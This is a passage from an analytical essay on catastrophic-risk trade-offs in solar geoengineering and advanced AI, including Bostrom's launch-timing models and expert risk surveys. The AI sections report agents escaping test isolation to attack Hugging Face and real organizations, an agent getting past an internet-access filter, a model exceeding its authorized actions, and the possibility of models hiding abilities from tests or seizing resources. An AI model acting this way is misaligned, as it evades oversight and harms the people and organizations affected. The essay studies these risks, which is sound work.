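Tang and Kemp make a related reply, using the example of a severe solar storm. A burst of charged particles from the Sun caused the most famous one, the Carrington Event, in 1859. A similar storm today would give governments less than a day's warning. It could cut off electricity in many countries for months or even years, and damage satellites, navigation and aircraft electronics. Backup aircraft would not help much if the same storm disabled them, or if nobody could fuel and guide them.

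Estimates of the chance of such a storm over the next decade or so range from 0.46% to 20.3%. If those rates held for a century, the chance of at least one storm would be between about 4.5% and 90%. This wide range mostly reflects how little is known about the risk. A nuclear war could damage electronics in a similar way. Tang and Kemp cite a model in which the chance of an accidental war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year.

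They also doubt that governments would act sensibly just because it was in their interest. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one estimate put the benefit of three billion extra vaccine doses at $17.4 trillion and the cost at no more than $120 billion. The estimated benefit was at least 145 times the cost, yet production remained far too low.

Parker and Irvine accept that a global nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic could stop injection permanently, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Backups would deal with most ordinary interruptions, including terrorist attacks and the collapse of one country, but would help much less in the rare disasters that matter most for the survival of civilization. Governments could store some aircraft and fuel where a solar storm would not damage them, but they would also need people able to fly the aircraft within months.

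The programme is also harder to end if many countries can continue it. If the aerosols turned out to be causing droughts in one region, the people there could not stop injection without persuading everyone else. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that poor and powerless people would suffer most from this.

### Does an emergency leave no choice?

In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberately intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) quotes Joshua Elliott, whose initiative organized the meeting, as saying it was increasingly clear that "we are screwed". He meant that existing policies could no longer lead to a safe and fair climate.

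Elliott may be right about existing policies, but that shows only how bad things are without injection. A desperately ill patient can still have good reason to refuse an operation that would probably kill her. To justify injection, its supporters also need to show that it is less dangerous than the emergency.

The lesser-evil argument holds that if governments fail to cut emissions, people may one day have to choose between catastrophic warming and geoengineering. Geoengineering would be the lesser evil, so scientists should start preparing it now. In 2010, Gardiner criticized this argument for assuming only two options and for saying too little about who had created the emergency. People who could have prevented it would owe something to those who suffered from it, whether or not they used geoengineering. People worried about such a future should also consider other ways to prepare, such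 as helping those whom warming would drive from their homes.

These are good reasons to reject the argument as an excuse for doing nothing about emissions, but weaker reasons to refuse geoengineering once an emergency arrives. A man who carelessly sets fire to his kitchen should still break his neighbour's window to reach a hose, though he should pay for the window afterwards. Besides, someone born in 2040 would have done little to cause an emergency in 2060.

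Jana Sillmann and colleagues argued in 2015 that climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate. One difficulty is deciding what counts as an emergency. Scientists can measure how fast an ice sheet is melting, but whether the melting justifies an extreme measure is also a political judgment. Scientists also may not recognize a tipping point, beyond which a change continues by itself, until it is too late to prevent the change.

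Timing is a serious problem for the emergency argument. Baum and colleagues suggest that if scientists saw that a major ice sheet might be about to collapse, aerosols could perhaps cool the planet enough to prevent the collapse. But they also estimate that developing and deploying the technology would take roughly ten years. If governments started from nothing and then injected the full amount at once, they would get about a quarter of the eventual cooling after 11 years and half after 20. An ice sheet being melted from below by warm seawater might take even longer to respond, because the deep ocean cools slowly.

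Injecting aerosols could not stop this summer's heatwave, and it might come too late for an ice sheet on the edge of collapse. It would be much more useful against several decades of dangerous heat or failing harvests. But a crisis that lasts decades also gives people time to compare their options, so they can't claim to have no choice.

Governments could shorten the delay by preparing aircraft in advance, but they would still have to choose between acting quickly and acting carefully. Parker and Irvine recommend increasing the cooling slowly and watching for harm, so that people can discover problems while it is still safe to stop. In a sudden emergency, governments would be tempted to start with a large programme instead. Tang and Kemp expect injection to be most likely in such a high-warming crisis, when termination shock would also be worst.

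### Comparing one risk with the other

A better approach is to compare the dangers of injecting and not injecting aerosols and, as Baum and colleagues propose, choose whichever makes the permanent destruction of advanced civilization less likely. This is the survival comparison again, applied to the danger of a double catastrophe if aerosols are injected and of ordinary warming if they are not.

Let $q$ be the chance that a disaster ends the programme before it is safe to stop. Let $d$ be the chance that civilization never recovers from such a disaster followed by termination shock, and $c$ the chance that it never recovers from the same disaster if nobody had used aerosols. Finally, let $w$ be the chance that warming destroys civilization if there is no such disaster. If injection would remove that last danger, it makes survival more likely when

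$$qd < qc + (1-q)w, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad w > \frac{q(d-c)}{1-q}$$

Suppose civilization has a 20% chance of never recovering from a disaster that stops aerosol injection, and termination shock raises that chance to 30%. If the chance of such a disaster is 9.5%, the programme is worth the risk if warming has more than about a 1% chance of destroying civilization by itself. If the chance of such a disaster is 63%, that threshold rises to about 17%.

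Nobody knows the real numbers, and Tang and Kemp call the comparison largely unanswerable for now, partly because scientists have done little research on very high levels of warming. The assumption that injection would make recovery harder could also be wrong. Baum and colleagues note that a society protected from gradual warming might be richer and stronger when the disaster struck. They add that a short burst of heat might end before it melted the ice sheets, at least if survivors could restart the injections. But *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* raises the possibility of termination triggering other disasters, such as the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents.

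A small programme is much easier to defend. If aerosols offset no more than about 0.4 °C, people could stop using them suddenly without a serious termination shock, so $d$ would be close to $c$. By Baum's criterion, such a programme might not pose a great downside dilemma, though it could still harm some regions. It would also do some good. Parker and Irvine cite research suggesting that an extra half degree of warming, from 1.5 to 2 °C, could mean significantly worse heatwaves, coral bleaching and damage to tropical farming. But if warming peaked at 2.2 to 3.6 °C, people would still face 1.8 to 3.2 °C.

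The main difficulty with a small aerosol programme would be keeping it small. Once the aircraft were flying, every bad summer would bring demands for a little more cooling, and each increase might look harmless compared with the last. Tang and Kemp think a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk, but they doubt that governments could run one well for decades.

If only survival matters, the case for a large aerosol programme is weak unless warming could end civilization. Anyone who also cares about welfare has more reason to accept some risk, because the heat could last for centuries and kill huge numbers of people. In 2014, Baum thought warming was not yet bad enough to justify the risk and more research should come before a decision. The world is hotter now, but a large programme is still hard to justify while governments could start with a small one and learn from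 it.

### Would it weaken emissions cuts?

Many people worry that if injection were available, governments would do less to cut emissions. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, meaning that protection from a danger makes people less careful about it. For example, a driver with good insurance might park on a street he would otherwise avoid.

In *Geoengineering*, the economist Gernot Wagner points out that people usually make this argument against policies they already dislike. Opponents of birth control, for example, say that it encourages unprotected sex. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but an argument can be correct even if the people who use it are biased.

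However, Baum and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that fear of geoengineering's side effects might alarm governments into cutting emissions. This seems most plausible before injection begins, when governments could still avoid it by making those cuts. Once injection began, temperatures would be lower and the danger less visible, so governments might find expensive cuts harder to defend. Fossil fuel companies would also have a reason to argue for more aerosols.

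Malm (2022), in *The Future Is the Termination Shock*, asks whether injection might be combined with radical emissions cuts, shielding people from the worst heat while they dealt with the cause. The cuts would make the programme smaller and shorter. If governments delayed them instead, the extra warming would make the programme longer and any termination shock worse. Offsetting one more degree would add about 50 years to the phase-out. Over those years alone, the chance of a disaster able to stop injection would be about 5% if the yearly chance were 0.1%, and 39.5% if it were 1%. Even a modest effect on emissions could therefore matter a great deal.

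### Where geoengineering stood in late 2026

By late 2026, geoengineering was still mostly a subject of research. POST puts worldwide research funding from 2007 to 2025 at around $340 million, half of it public. Companies and philanthropists provided over $60 million in 2025 alone. Most researchers use computer models, but ARIA, a British government-sponsored funding agency, is supporting five small outdoor experiments. The UK government opposes deployment and has no plans for it.

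Private companies have moved faster than most governments. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing balloons containing sulphur dioxide in 2022 and selling credits for the cooling. Stardust Solutions, which is developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025. Lazard (2026) warns in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to be seeking a strategic advantage from the technology, while regulation lags.

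Other governments want to restrict geoengineering. Tennessee banned it in 2024 and Florida did so in 2025. According to Church's *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (2026), the Council of the European Union called in April 2026 for a moratorium on deploying technologies that reflect sunlight, in addition to an existing moratorium under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Church, who campaigns against geoengineering, wants a permanent ban and reports growing support for one among African ministers and Pacific island states. But there is still no binding international agreement designed specifically for solar geoengineering research. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers policymakers four scenarios for 2036, so they can test their plans before they have to decide.

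Scientists disagree about how much more research would help. A United Nations Environment Programme working paper published in May 2026 concluded that the evidence did not support reflecting sunlight as a viable climate solution, but called for further study. Church replies that nobody can test the full effects without a large and lengthy deployment, which would be an experiment on the whole Earth.

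Small experiments can still answer some questions. Roberts mentions a twofold disagreement about the basic physics of aerosols, which outdoor tests might help to resolve. POST describes small experiments as releasing between one kilogram and one tonne of material, whereas cooling the Earth by up to 1 °C would take 12 million tonnes. Tests that small can show how particles form and spread, but not how they would affect the monsoon. Parker and Irvine suggest that scientists could study those effects during a programme small enough to stop safely. Such a programme would still change the climate for everyone, including people who had never agreed to it.

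## Should a world in trouble take the risk of advanced AI?

Baum imagines a future in which geoengineering has turned out to be unsafe or undesirable, warming is doing great harm, major countries are on the brink of nuclear war, and poverty is rampant, with no hope of improvement. He thinks launching an AGI could then start to look attractive. The right choice for the long-term success of civilization might be to launch it or to suffer through without it.

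Some of these troubles justify more risk than others. For someone who cares only about survival, the threat of nuclear war justifies accepting more risk from launching the AI, but poverty does so only if it makes collapse more likely. The lack of hope matters a great deal because a temporary hardship justifies much less risk than a permanent one. It also matters that the alternatives have failed, because even people who may be right to take a desperate risk should look for a safer option first.

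### Baum's three complications

Baum gives three reasons why deciding whether to build an AGI is hard, even though refusing would leave humanity in control of its own fate.

One consideration is the size of the benefit. He compares a friendly AGI to a genie that interprets every wish as its master meant it. It might end poverty and pollution, or let the population grow a thousandfold with no loss in quality of life. By expected value, a benefit that large would justify a large risk, but only if refusing AGI now means giving it up for good. If people could build a safe AGI thirty years later, launching early would gain them only thirty more years of its benefits. Nick Bostrom has modelled this trade-off between speed and safety.

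Another is that humanity might die out anyway, as in Baum's puzzle with the 50% and 60% risks.

Finally, nuclear weapons require exotic materials, but Baum thought people could develop an AGI on any sufficiently powerful computer. Avoiding the danger might therefore mean giving up much of modern computing. In the 2014 film *Transcendence*, people shut down an AI that is taking over the world and lose the internet with it. Baum notes that they might have done better to leave it running, since a civilization without electronics could have poor long-term prospects.

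This complication is partly out of date. Companies now build the most capable AI systems in huge data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* gives a sense of the scale, though the figure covers all capital spending by the four companies. A government could stop projects of that size without confiscating personal computers. Finished models are harder to withdraw, because some developers publish theirs for anyone to copy.

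### How an AGI could kill everyone

Baum's example is an AGI programmed to excel at chess. It turns the planet into a computer for calculating better moves, and everyone dies as a side effect.

Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that people can build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to gain power, because evolution is unlikely to have reached the limit of intelligence and thinking does not seem to require a biological brain. He also thinks they can do it in the not-too-distant future. He warns that the machine's goals may be very different from ours unless its developers align them with human values. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources, so it could come into conflict with people without any malice. It would not need robots, since it could persuade people to act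 for it.

Häggström thinks the timing is the part most open to reasonable debate. His evidence for the danger of misaligned goals includes experiments in which current AI systems behaved in ways their developers had tried to prevent. These experiments are good evidence that alignment is unsolved, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to take over the world. They also don't establish how likely such an attempt would be to succeed.

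### Many releases instead of one launch

Baum wrote about launching an AGI as if it would be a single decision on a single day, as the Trinity test was. Companies have instead released a long series of models, most somewhat more capable than the last. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described the model as "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. Häggström compares this with the Los Alamos report on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, which also ended by recommending more work.

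Building advanced AI step by step lets people learn from each model before they build the next, but it also means that no single step looks like the decision to take the gamble. If the danger grows gradually from one model to the next, people can turn back in time. If it jumps suddenly, they will have learned nothing about the dangerous model from the earlier ones.

Developers test each model for dangerous abilities to try to find the point at which AI becomes too risky. Häggström doubts that this works. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in use, and a model that recognizes a test might hide its abilities. Testers also have to run the model, so some of the danger comes before it is released.

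That last worry proved practical. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. This happened without a launch that anyone could have approved or forbidden. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack.

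### Would AI remove the other dangers?

Baum's second complication depends on a successful AGI making the other threats go away. It might help to design vaccines or cheap clean energy, for example. But Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that it would also make new dangers easier to find and build, even if it never disobeyed anyone. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

Nielsen's main example is a request from a doomsday cult for help with a biological weapon. One such cult was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of whom hoped to bring about the apocalypse. It tried several times to use chemical and biological weapons, and its attacks killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

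Nielsen argues that some people will build AI systems that help with dangerous requests, even though a well-aligned system would refuse. He expects armies and open-source groups to draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places. Existing safeguards are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a published model far more helpful with dangerous biology. Nielsen also doubts that people can have the benefits of deep scientific knowledge without the dangers. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and electronics, and also to nuclear weapons.

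Nielsen accepts that there is a good reply. People have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, as they did when the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer. They could control laboratory equipment and watch for suspicious orders, with AI to help them. Nielsen expects this to work in the short term, but he worries that discoveries will eventually arrive faster than institutions can adapt, and that some attacks may be much easier to carry out than to defend against.

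Nobody knows which side will win that race, but comparing the chances of survival with and without an AGI shows how much depends on it. Suppose civilization has a 90% chance of surviving the century without an AGI. Successfully launching one might reduce the 10% risk but add a continuing danger, such as new weapons.

| What a successful AGI does | Chance of surviving the century after a successful launch | Highest acceptable launch risk |
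|---|---|---|
| Removes all the other dangers | 100% | 10% |
| Halves the other dangers | 95% | 5.3% |
| Halves them and adds a 3% danger | about 92% | 2.3% |
| Halves them and adds a 6% danger | about 89% | none |

In the last row, even a perfectly safe launch leaves civilization slightly worse off. A person who wants an AGI because the world is dangerous therefore needs to believe it will remove more danger than it adds, which is a separate question from whether its developers can control it.

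In Baum's desperate world, the crisis that makes an AGI attractive could also make it more dangerous. If two countries are already close to war, each may fear that the other is about to gain a decisive weapon from its AI, and one of them might attack first. Cyberattacks would be damaging in peacetime, but countries this close to war could mistake them for the start of one.

### How likely do experts think catastrophe is?

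The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered it. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

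AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four differently worded versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the fourth. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, when asked what would follow if AI could outperform humans at every task.

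Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he declined because many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger of AI. About 14% of those invited took part. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the survey's estimates of the danger are too high, though it is hard to say by how much.

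The audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% before the event began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this result and the researchers' survey partly to the kind of person who chooses to attend. The organizers had also changed the wording of the question slightly, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years since the survey.

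Individual experts disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, is listed at 10–20% and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, at 20%. Their estimates cover different outcomes. Some meant extinction, and others included the permanent loss of human control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization.

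Expertise in building AI may not qualify someone to estimate its risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, so some low estimates may come from people who have not considered the arguments. But those who know the arguments best often study them because they were already worried, so their estimates are not neutral either.

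None of these figures is precise enough to settle the decision, which can depend on whether one uses the survey's median or its mean. One example is the world with a 90% chance of surviving the century, if the survey's answers are treated as the launch risk over the same period. At the median risk of 5%, launching improves the odds of survival if an AGI removes about half of the other dangers and adds none. At the mean of 16.2%, launching worsens the odds even if an AGI removes every other danger.

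### The Faust parameter

A person could skip the full calculation and just ask how much risk they would accept. In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this number a "Faust parameter", after the scholar in German legend who sells his soul to the devil for knowledge. He defined it as the highest chance of existential catastrophe someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

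Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI on detecting AI-written text, used the term for the risk a person would accept in exchange for knowledge. Häggström later used it more broadly, for the risk a person would accept from continued AI development as a whole. He reads Aaronson as accepting 2% because AI might save us from other threats. But in the original essay, the number depends on curiosity. Aaronson also describes himself as a pessimist about the climate, war and the survival of democracy, and he wants to see whether AI can help, though he says he doesn't know if it can.

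With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths. It is also nearly 7,000 times the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb, when he thought the alternative was Nazi rule. Compton's limit may have been stricter than his situation required, but it is still strange that he would accept so much less risk to avoid Nazi rule than someone else would accept to learn the true theory of quantum gravity.

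The median researcher's estimate of 5% is more than twice Aaronson's limit. If that estimate is right and knowledge is the only benefit of AI, he should refuse the bargain.

Häggström declines to name his own Faust parameter, except to say that it is well below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He thinks AI companies should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that they have failed to do so. He also warns against applying a figure like 2% to each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6, and for every new version of the rival models Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance of surviving $n$ such releases is

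$$0.98^n$$

If each release carries a 2% risk, the total risk after 34 releases is about 50%. Five companies that each released three models a year would reach 34 releases in a little over two years. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or roughly 1 in 1,700.

This calculation assumes that the risk of each release is independent, as in Russian roulette. Releases might instead be like atomic tests, where one safe test shows that similar ones are safe too. Suppose there is a 2% chance that models of a certain kind are deadly, and that if one of them is safe, they all are. Then the risk of releasing all 34 is only 2%. The truth is probably in between, because one model's safety is some evidence about the next, but companies build new models to do things the old ones couldn't. The risk per release might also rise as models become more capable, in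 which case 34 releases could be more dangerous than in Häggström's example.

Limiting the risk from each model does not limit the total risk. Stefánsson found the same problem with judging pesticides one at a time, and it is worse with AI because competing companies release the models. OpenAI can count its own models, but it cannot control how much risk DeepSeek adds.

### Do people build AI because other solutions have failed?

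Baum suggests that improving people's lives could make an AGI less tempting, though he says this depends on how AGI development proceeds. The suggestion is useful only if hardship is part of the reason people build AGI, and some influential people do give it as a reason.

In October 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet its climate goals while supplying the energy AI demands. ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* reports that Schmidt said the world would miss those goals in any case because it was not organized to meet them. He would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* reports that he also said conservation would not achieve the goals.

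Schmidt's argument is close to Baum's, since Schmidt treats a failing baseline as a reason to gamble. But further emissions still do harm after a climate goal has been missed. If AI's energy use adds to warming and the promised solutions don't come, the gamble will have made the baseline worse. Elsayed-Ali (2025) points out that Google and Microsoft often promote their use of AI for sustainability, although their own emissions have surged.

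Schmidt was also defending AI's use of electricity, not a chance that it would kill everyone. And he had a financial reason to like the bet, since he has a large stake in companies that build AI, as Marcus notes in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*.

In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, from 2026, the investor argues that progress outside computing has slowed since the 1970s. He says that airliners are slower than Concorde was, and that life expectancy is rising less quickly. The world also produces around 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s without making 100 times as much progress. He doesn't think this stagnation can last, because government deficits and student debt depend on a lot of future growth. Without growth, he says, people can get ahead only by taking from each other.

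In The Spectator's *I've been allergic to AI for a long time* (2025), he reluctantly supported AI. He said he dislikes plenty about it, including the chance that a few companies will capture most of the gains and that it will replace more workers than it helps. But if society has no other source of growth, he said, "we would be out of our minds not to take it".

The case for taking the risk depends on how desperate the circumstances are and whether there are other ways out. In the Salient interview, Thiel says there are a decent number of good ideas in nuclear power and biotechnology, and that regulation is the main obstacle to using them. So by his account, society may have other ways to grow. A stagnating rich country is also far less desperate than the world Baum describes, with its rampant poverty and looming nuclear war. Thiel seems sincere in thinking that things are going badly, but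 he was also an early investor in OpenAI.

### Profit and rivalry

Häggström considers why AI companies continue when their leaders have spoken openly about the danger. He suggests four motives, while admitting that guessing at other people's psychology is risky:

- someone else will build it if they don't
- it is safer for humanity if they get there before their rivals
- they are confident that they can solve the problems in time
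- they want to succeed in the market

Escape from hardship is not among the listed motives for building advanced AI. The idea that humanity is safer if one's own company wins has shaped the industry from the beginning. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but did not trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI did not trust OpenAI. Aaronson recalls friends in 2023 accusing OpenAI of drawing Google into the race they had hoped to avoid.

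The timing of AI development also fits profit and rivalry better than hardship as the main cause. If hardship were driving it, development should speed up in bad times and slow down in good ones. Instead, some of the world's richest companies are paying for it during an investment boom. The four companies in the Tom's Hardware report planned to spend 77% more in 2026 than in 2025. They may expect AI to relieve a great deal of hardship. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written of "fixing the climate" as one of AI's future triumphs, but he listed it beside founding a space colony, as something to look forward to.

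Even if poverty ended, the leaders of an AI company could still feel desperate. If their laboratory fell behind, its investors and best researchers might leave, and the leaders might then prefer a dangerous shortcut to certain defeat. They would be gambling for resurrection, like a leader who is losing a war.

Hardship could still play a larger role in decisions to build advanced AI later. A government facing famine, for example, might build an AGI that it would have banned in better times. But the present AI boom shows that people will take the risk even without such hardship.

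### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work because of safety problems. These pauses are the closest any AI company has come to abstaining.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, so the pause delayed its work somewhat but did not prevent the release.

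Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company halted its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the decision to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming training and said it would resume only when it was confident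 in its additional safeguards.

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. This is the clearest case of abstention, because OpenAI gave up a planned product and any earnings from it.

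In each case the company responded to something it had seen its models do, without needing to calculate the probability of extinction first. This is encouraging because it means a series of releases can produce warnings that people act on, as long as the warnings come before the disaster.

But these cases were easy compared with Baum's. The companies gave up time and sales, and the completed pauses lasted only weeks. In his desperate world, abstaining might mean forgoing a possible way to end a famine, perhaps for decades, and hungry people as well as investors would push to resume.

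Rivalry limits even the easy cases, because a company that stops alone may only let a competitor overtake it, so some company leaders now want an agreed slowdown. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

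## How long is it worth waiting for a technology to become safer?

A government that refuses a risky technology today can still use it later, once engineers have made it safer. But while it waits, the hardship continues and some people die before the benefits arrive. The choice is therefore often about when to use the technology, with never using it as one option.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

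*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity deciding whether to build advanced AI to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a bypass operation. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people already die every day without advanced AI. Without the operation, the patient may live for several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack. He might die during surgery, but if it succeeds he gains many years of better health. He may also be better off waiting for a more skilful surgeon, if his heart can last that long.

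Baum's sick and destitute roulette player is much like this patient. In Bostrom's version, everyone is the patient, because everyone is going to die. Ordinary ageing is the hardship, so the gamble can look attractive even without a war or a famine.

Bostrom's first model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

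$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

This is the welfare threshold again, with years of life as the measure of value.

At a 96% risk of immediate death, people alive today could expect to live 56 more years on average instead of 40, but only because the remaining 4% is a chance of living 1,400 years. The calculation behind the 97% figure includes only the life expectancy of people who already exist, so it leaves out the loss of all later generations. It also doesn't show that launching now is better than launching in ten years.

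### When to stop waiting

Suppose that people have a yearly chance $m_0$ of dying before the launch and $m_1$ after a successful one, and that safety research reduces the launch risk $p$ at a rate of $s$ a year. Another year of waiting cuts the launch risk by about $sp$. During that year a share $m_0$ of people die, each of whom loses a $1-p$ chance of a very long life. Everyone else gets an extra year of ordinary life first, which is worth a fraction $m_1$ of the long one. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

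$$sp + m_1 > m_0(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, while} \qquad p > \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+s}$$

People who want the longest life expectancy should launch when the risk has fallen to the figure on the right. In an appendix, Bostrom gives the best launch date for a risk that starts at $p_0$, which is the same rule solved for time:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{s}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+s)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Let $m_0$ be 1/40, $m_1$ be 1/1400, $s$ be 10% and the starting risk be 50%. In the first year, safety research reduces the risk by about five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die while waiting, but they had only an even chance of surviving the launch, so their deaths are about as bad as 1.25 points of risk. Waiting is clearly better. After roughly nine years, the risk has fallen to about 19%, and the benefit and harm of waiting another year are both about two points.

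For someone who counts years of life, a higher death rate justifies taking a bigger risk sooner. If an epidemic or a famine doubled the yearly death rate, following the rule would mean launching after only four years, at a risk of about 33%.

The pace of safety research has a stranger effect. The table shows how long to wait if the risk starts at 50%.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
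|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 3% | 44% | 4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
| 50% | 5% | 5 years |

Fast progress makes the wait short because the risk soon becomes small. Very slow progress favours launching at once because waiting achieves little. A heart patient whose surgeon improves by 1% a year would probably die before the improvement made much difference. If there is no progress, the first model applies, with its threshold of 97%. A long wait makes sense only if the starting risk is very high and research reduces it steadily but slowly. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, for example, the best wait is about 31 years.

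By this reasoning, if the risk is 50%, a company that has almost given up on making its AI safe has a better case for launching today than a company whose safety research is going well. The reasoning is valid for a dying patient, who has no use for an operation that becomes safe after his death. But humanity could still use a technology that becomes safe after everyone now alive has died, because new people will be alive by then.

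### Death, misery and impatience

Doubling the death rate is only one kind of hardship. People may also live just as long but in misery, and Bostrom allows for this by giving a year of life before the launch a different value from a year afterwards. He also considers people who are impatient, meaning that they care less about a year of life the further away it is. If a year before the launch is worth a fraction $q$ of a year after it, and people discount the future at a rate $\rho$, the risk at which to launch becomes

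$$\frac{m_0+\rho-q(m_1+\rho)}{m_0+\rho+s}$$

Here is what the formula gives for the same example, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Life before the launch | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| As good as life after it | launch at 19%, after 9.5 years | launch at 16%, after 11.6 years |
| Half as good | launch at 20%, after 9.3 years | launch at 26%, after 6.7 years |
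| Worth nothing | launch at 20%, after 9.2 years | launch at 35%, after 3.4 years |

If people don't discount future years, the quality of their present lives barely affects when they should launch. Even people whose present lives are worth nothing to them should launch only about three months earlier than people who are perfectly content. Nine bad years matter little compared with 1,400 good ones, so both groups mainly want to survive long enough to enjoy the good years.

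Discounting changes this because it makes distant years of life worth less. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. Contented people have more reason to wait, since launching would risk years they value for later ones they value much less, while miserable people have more reason to hurry because they want relief soon. Whether suffering justifies haste in this model therefore depends largely on how heavily people discount the future.

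The formula also assumes that a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40. Most people would probably say that the first extra decades matter more than the last ones. Bostrom allows for this with a standard formula from economics, in which a life containing $x$ good years has the value

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

The higher $\gamma$ is, the more cautious the person. Bostrom uses 0.26 as a typical value, based on studies of how people value length of life. If life after the launch is twice as good and people discount the future at 3%, the best wait in the example is just under seven years for someone who isn't cautious at all, 8.4 years for a typical person and nine years for a very cautious one.

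That is a modest change, but Bostrom's typical person is not very cautious. He says few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Someone with a $\gamma$ of 0.26 would refuse that bet, but would accept it if the risk of death fell from 50% to 40%. Anyone who would still refuse at 40% is more cautious than Bostrom's typical person, and should wait longer than the model's recommended time.

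### Waiting for long-term survival

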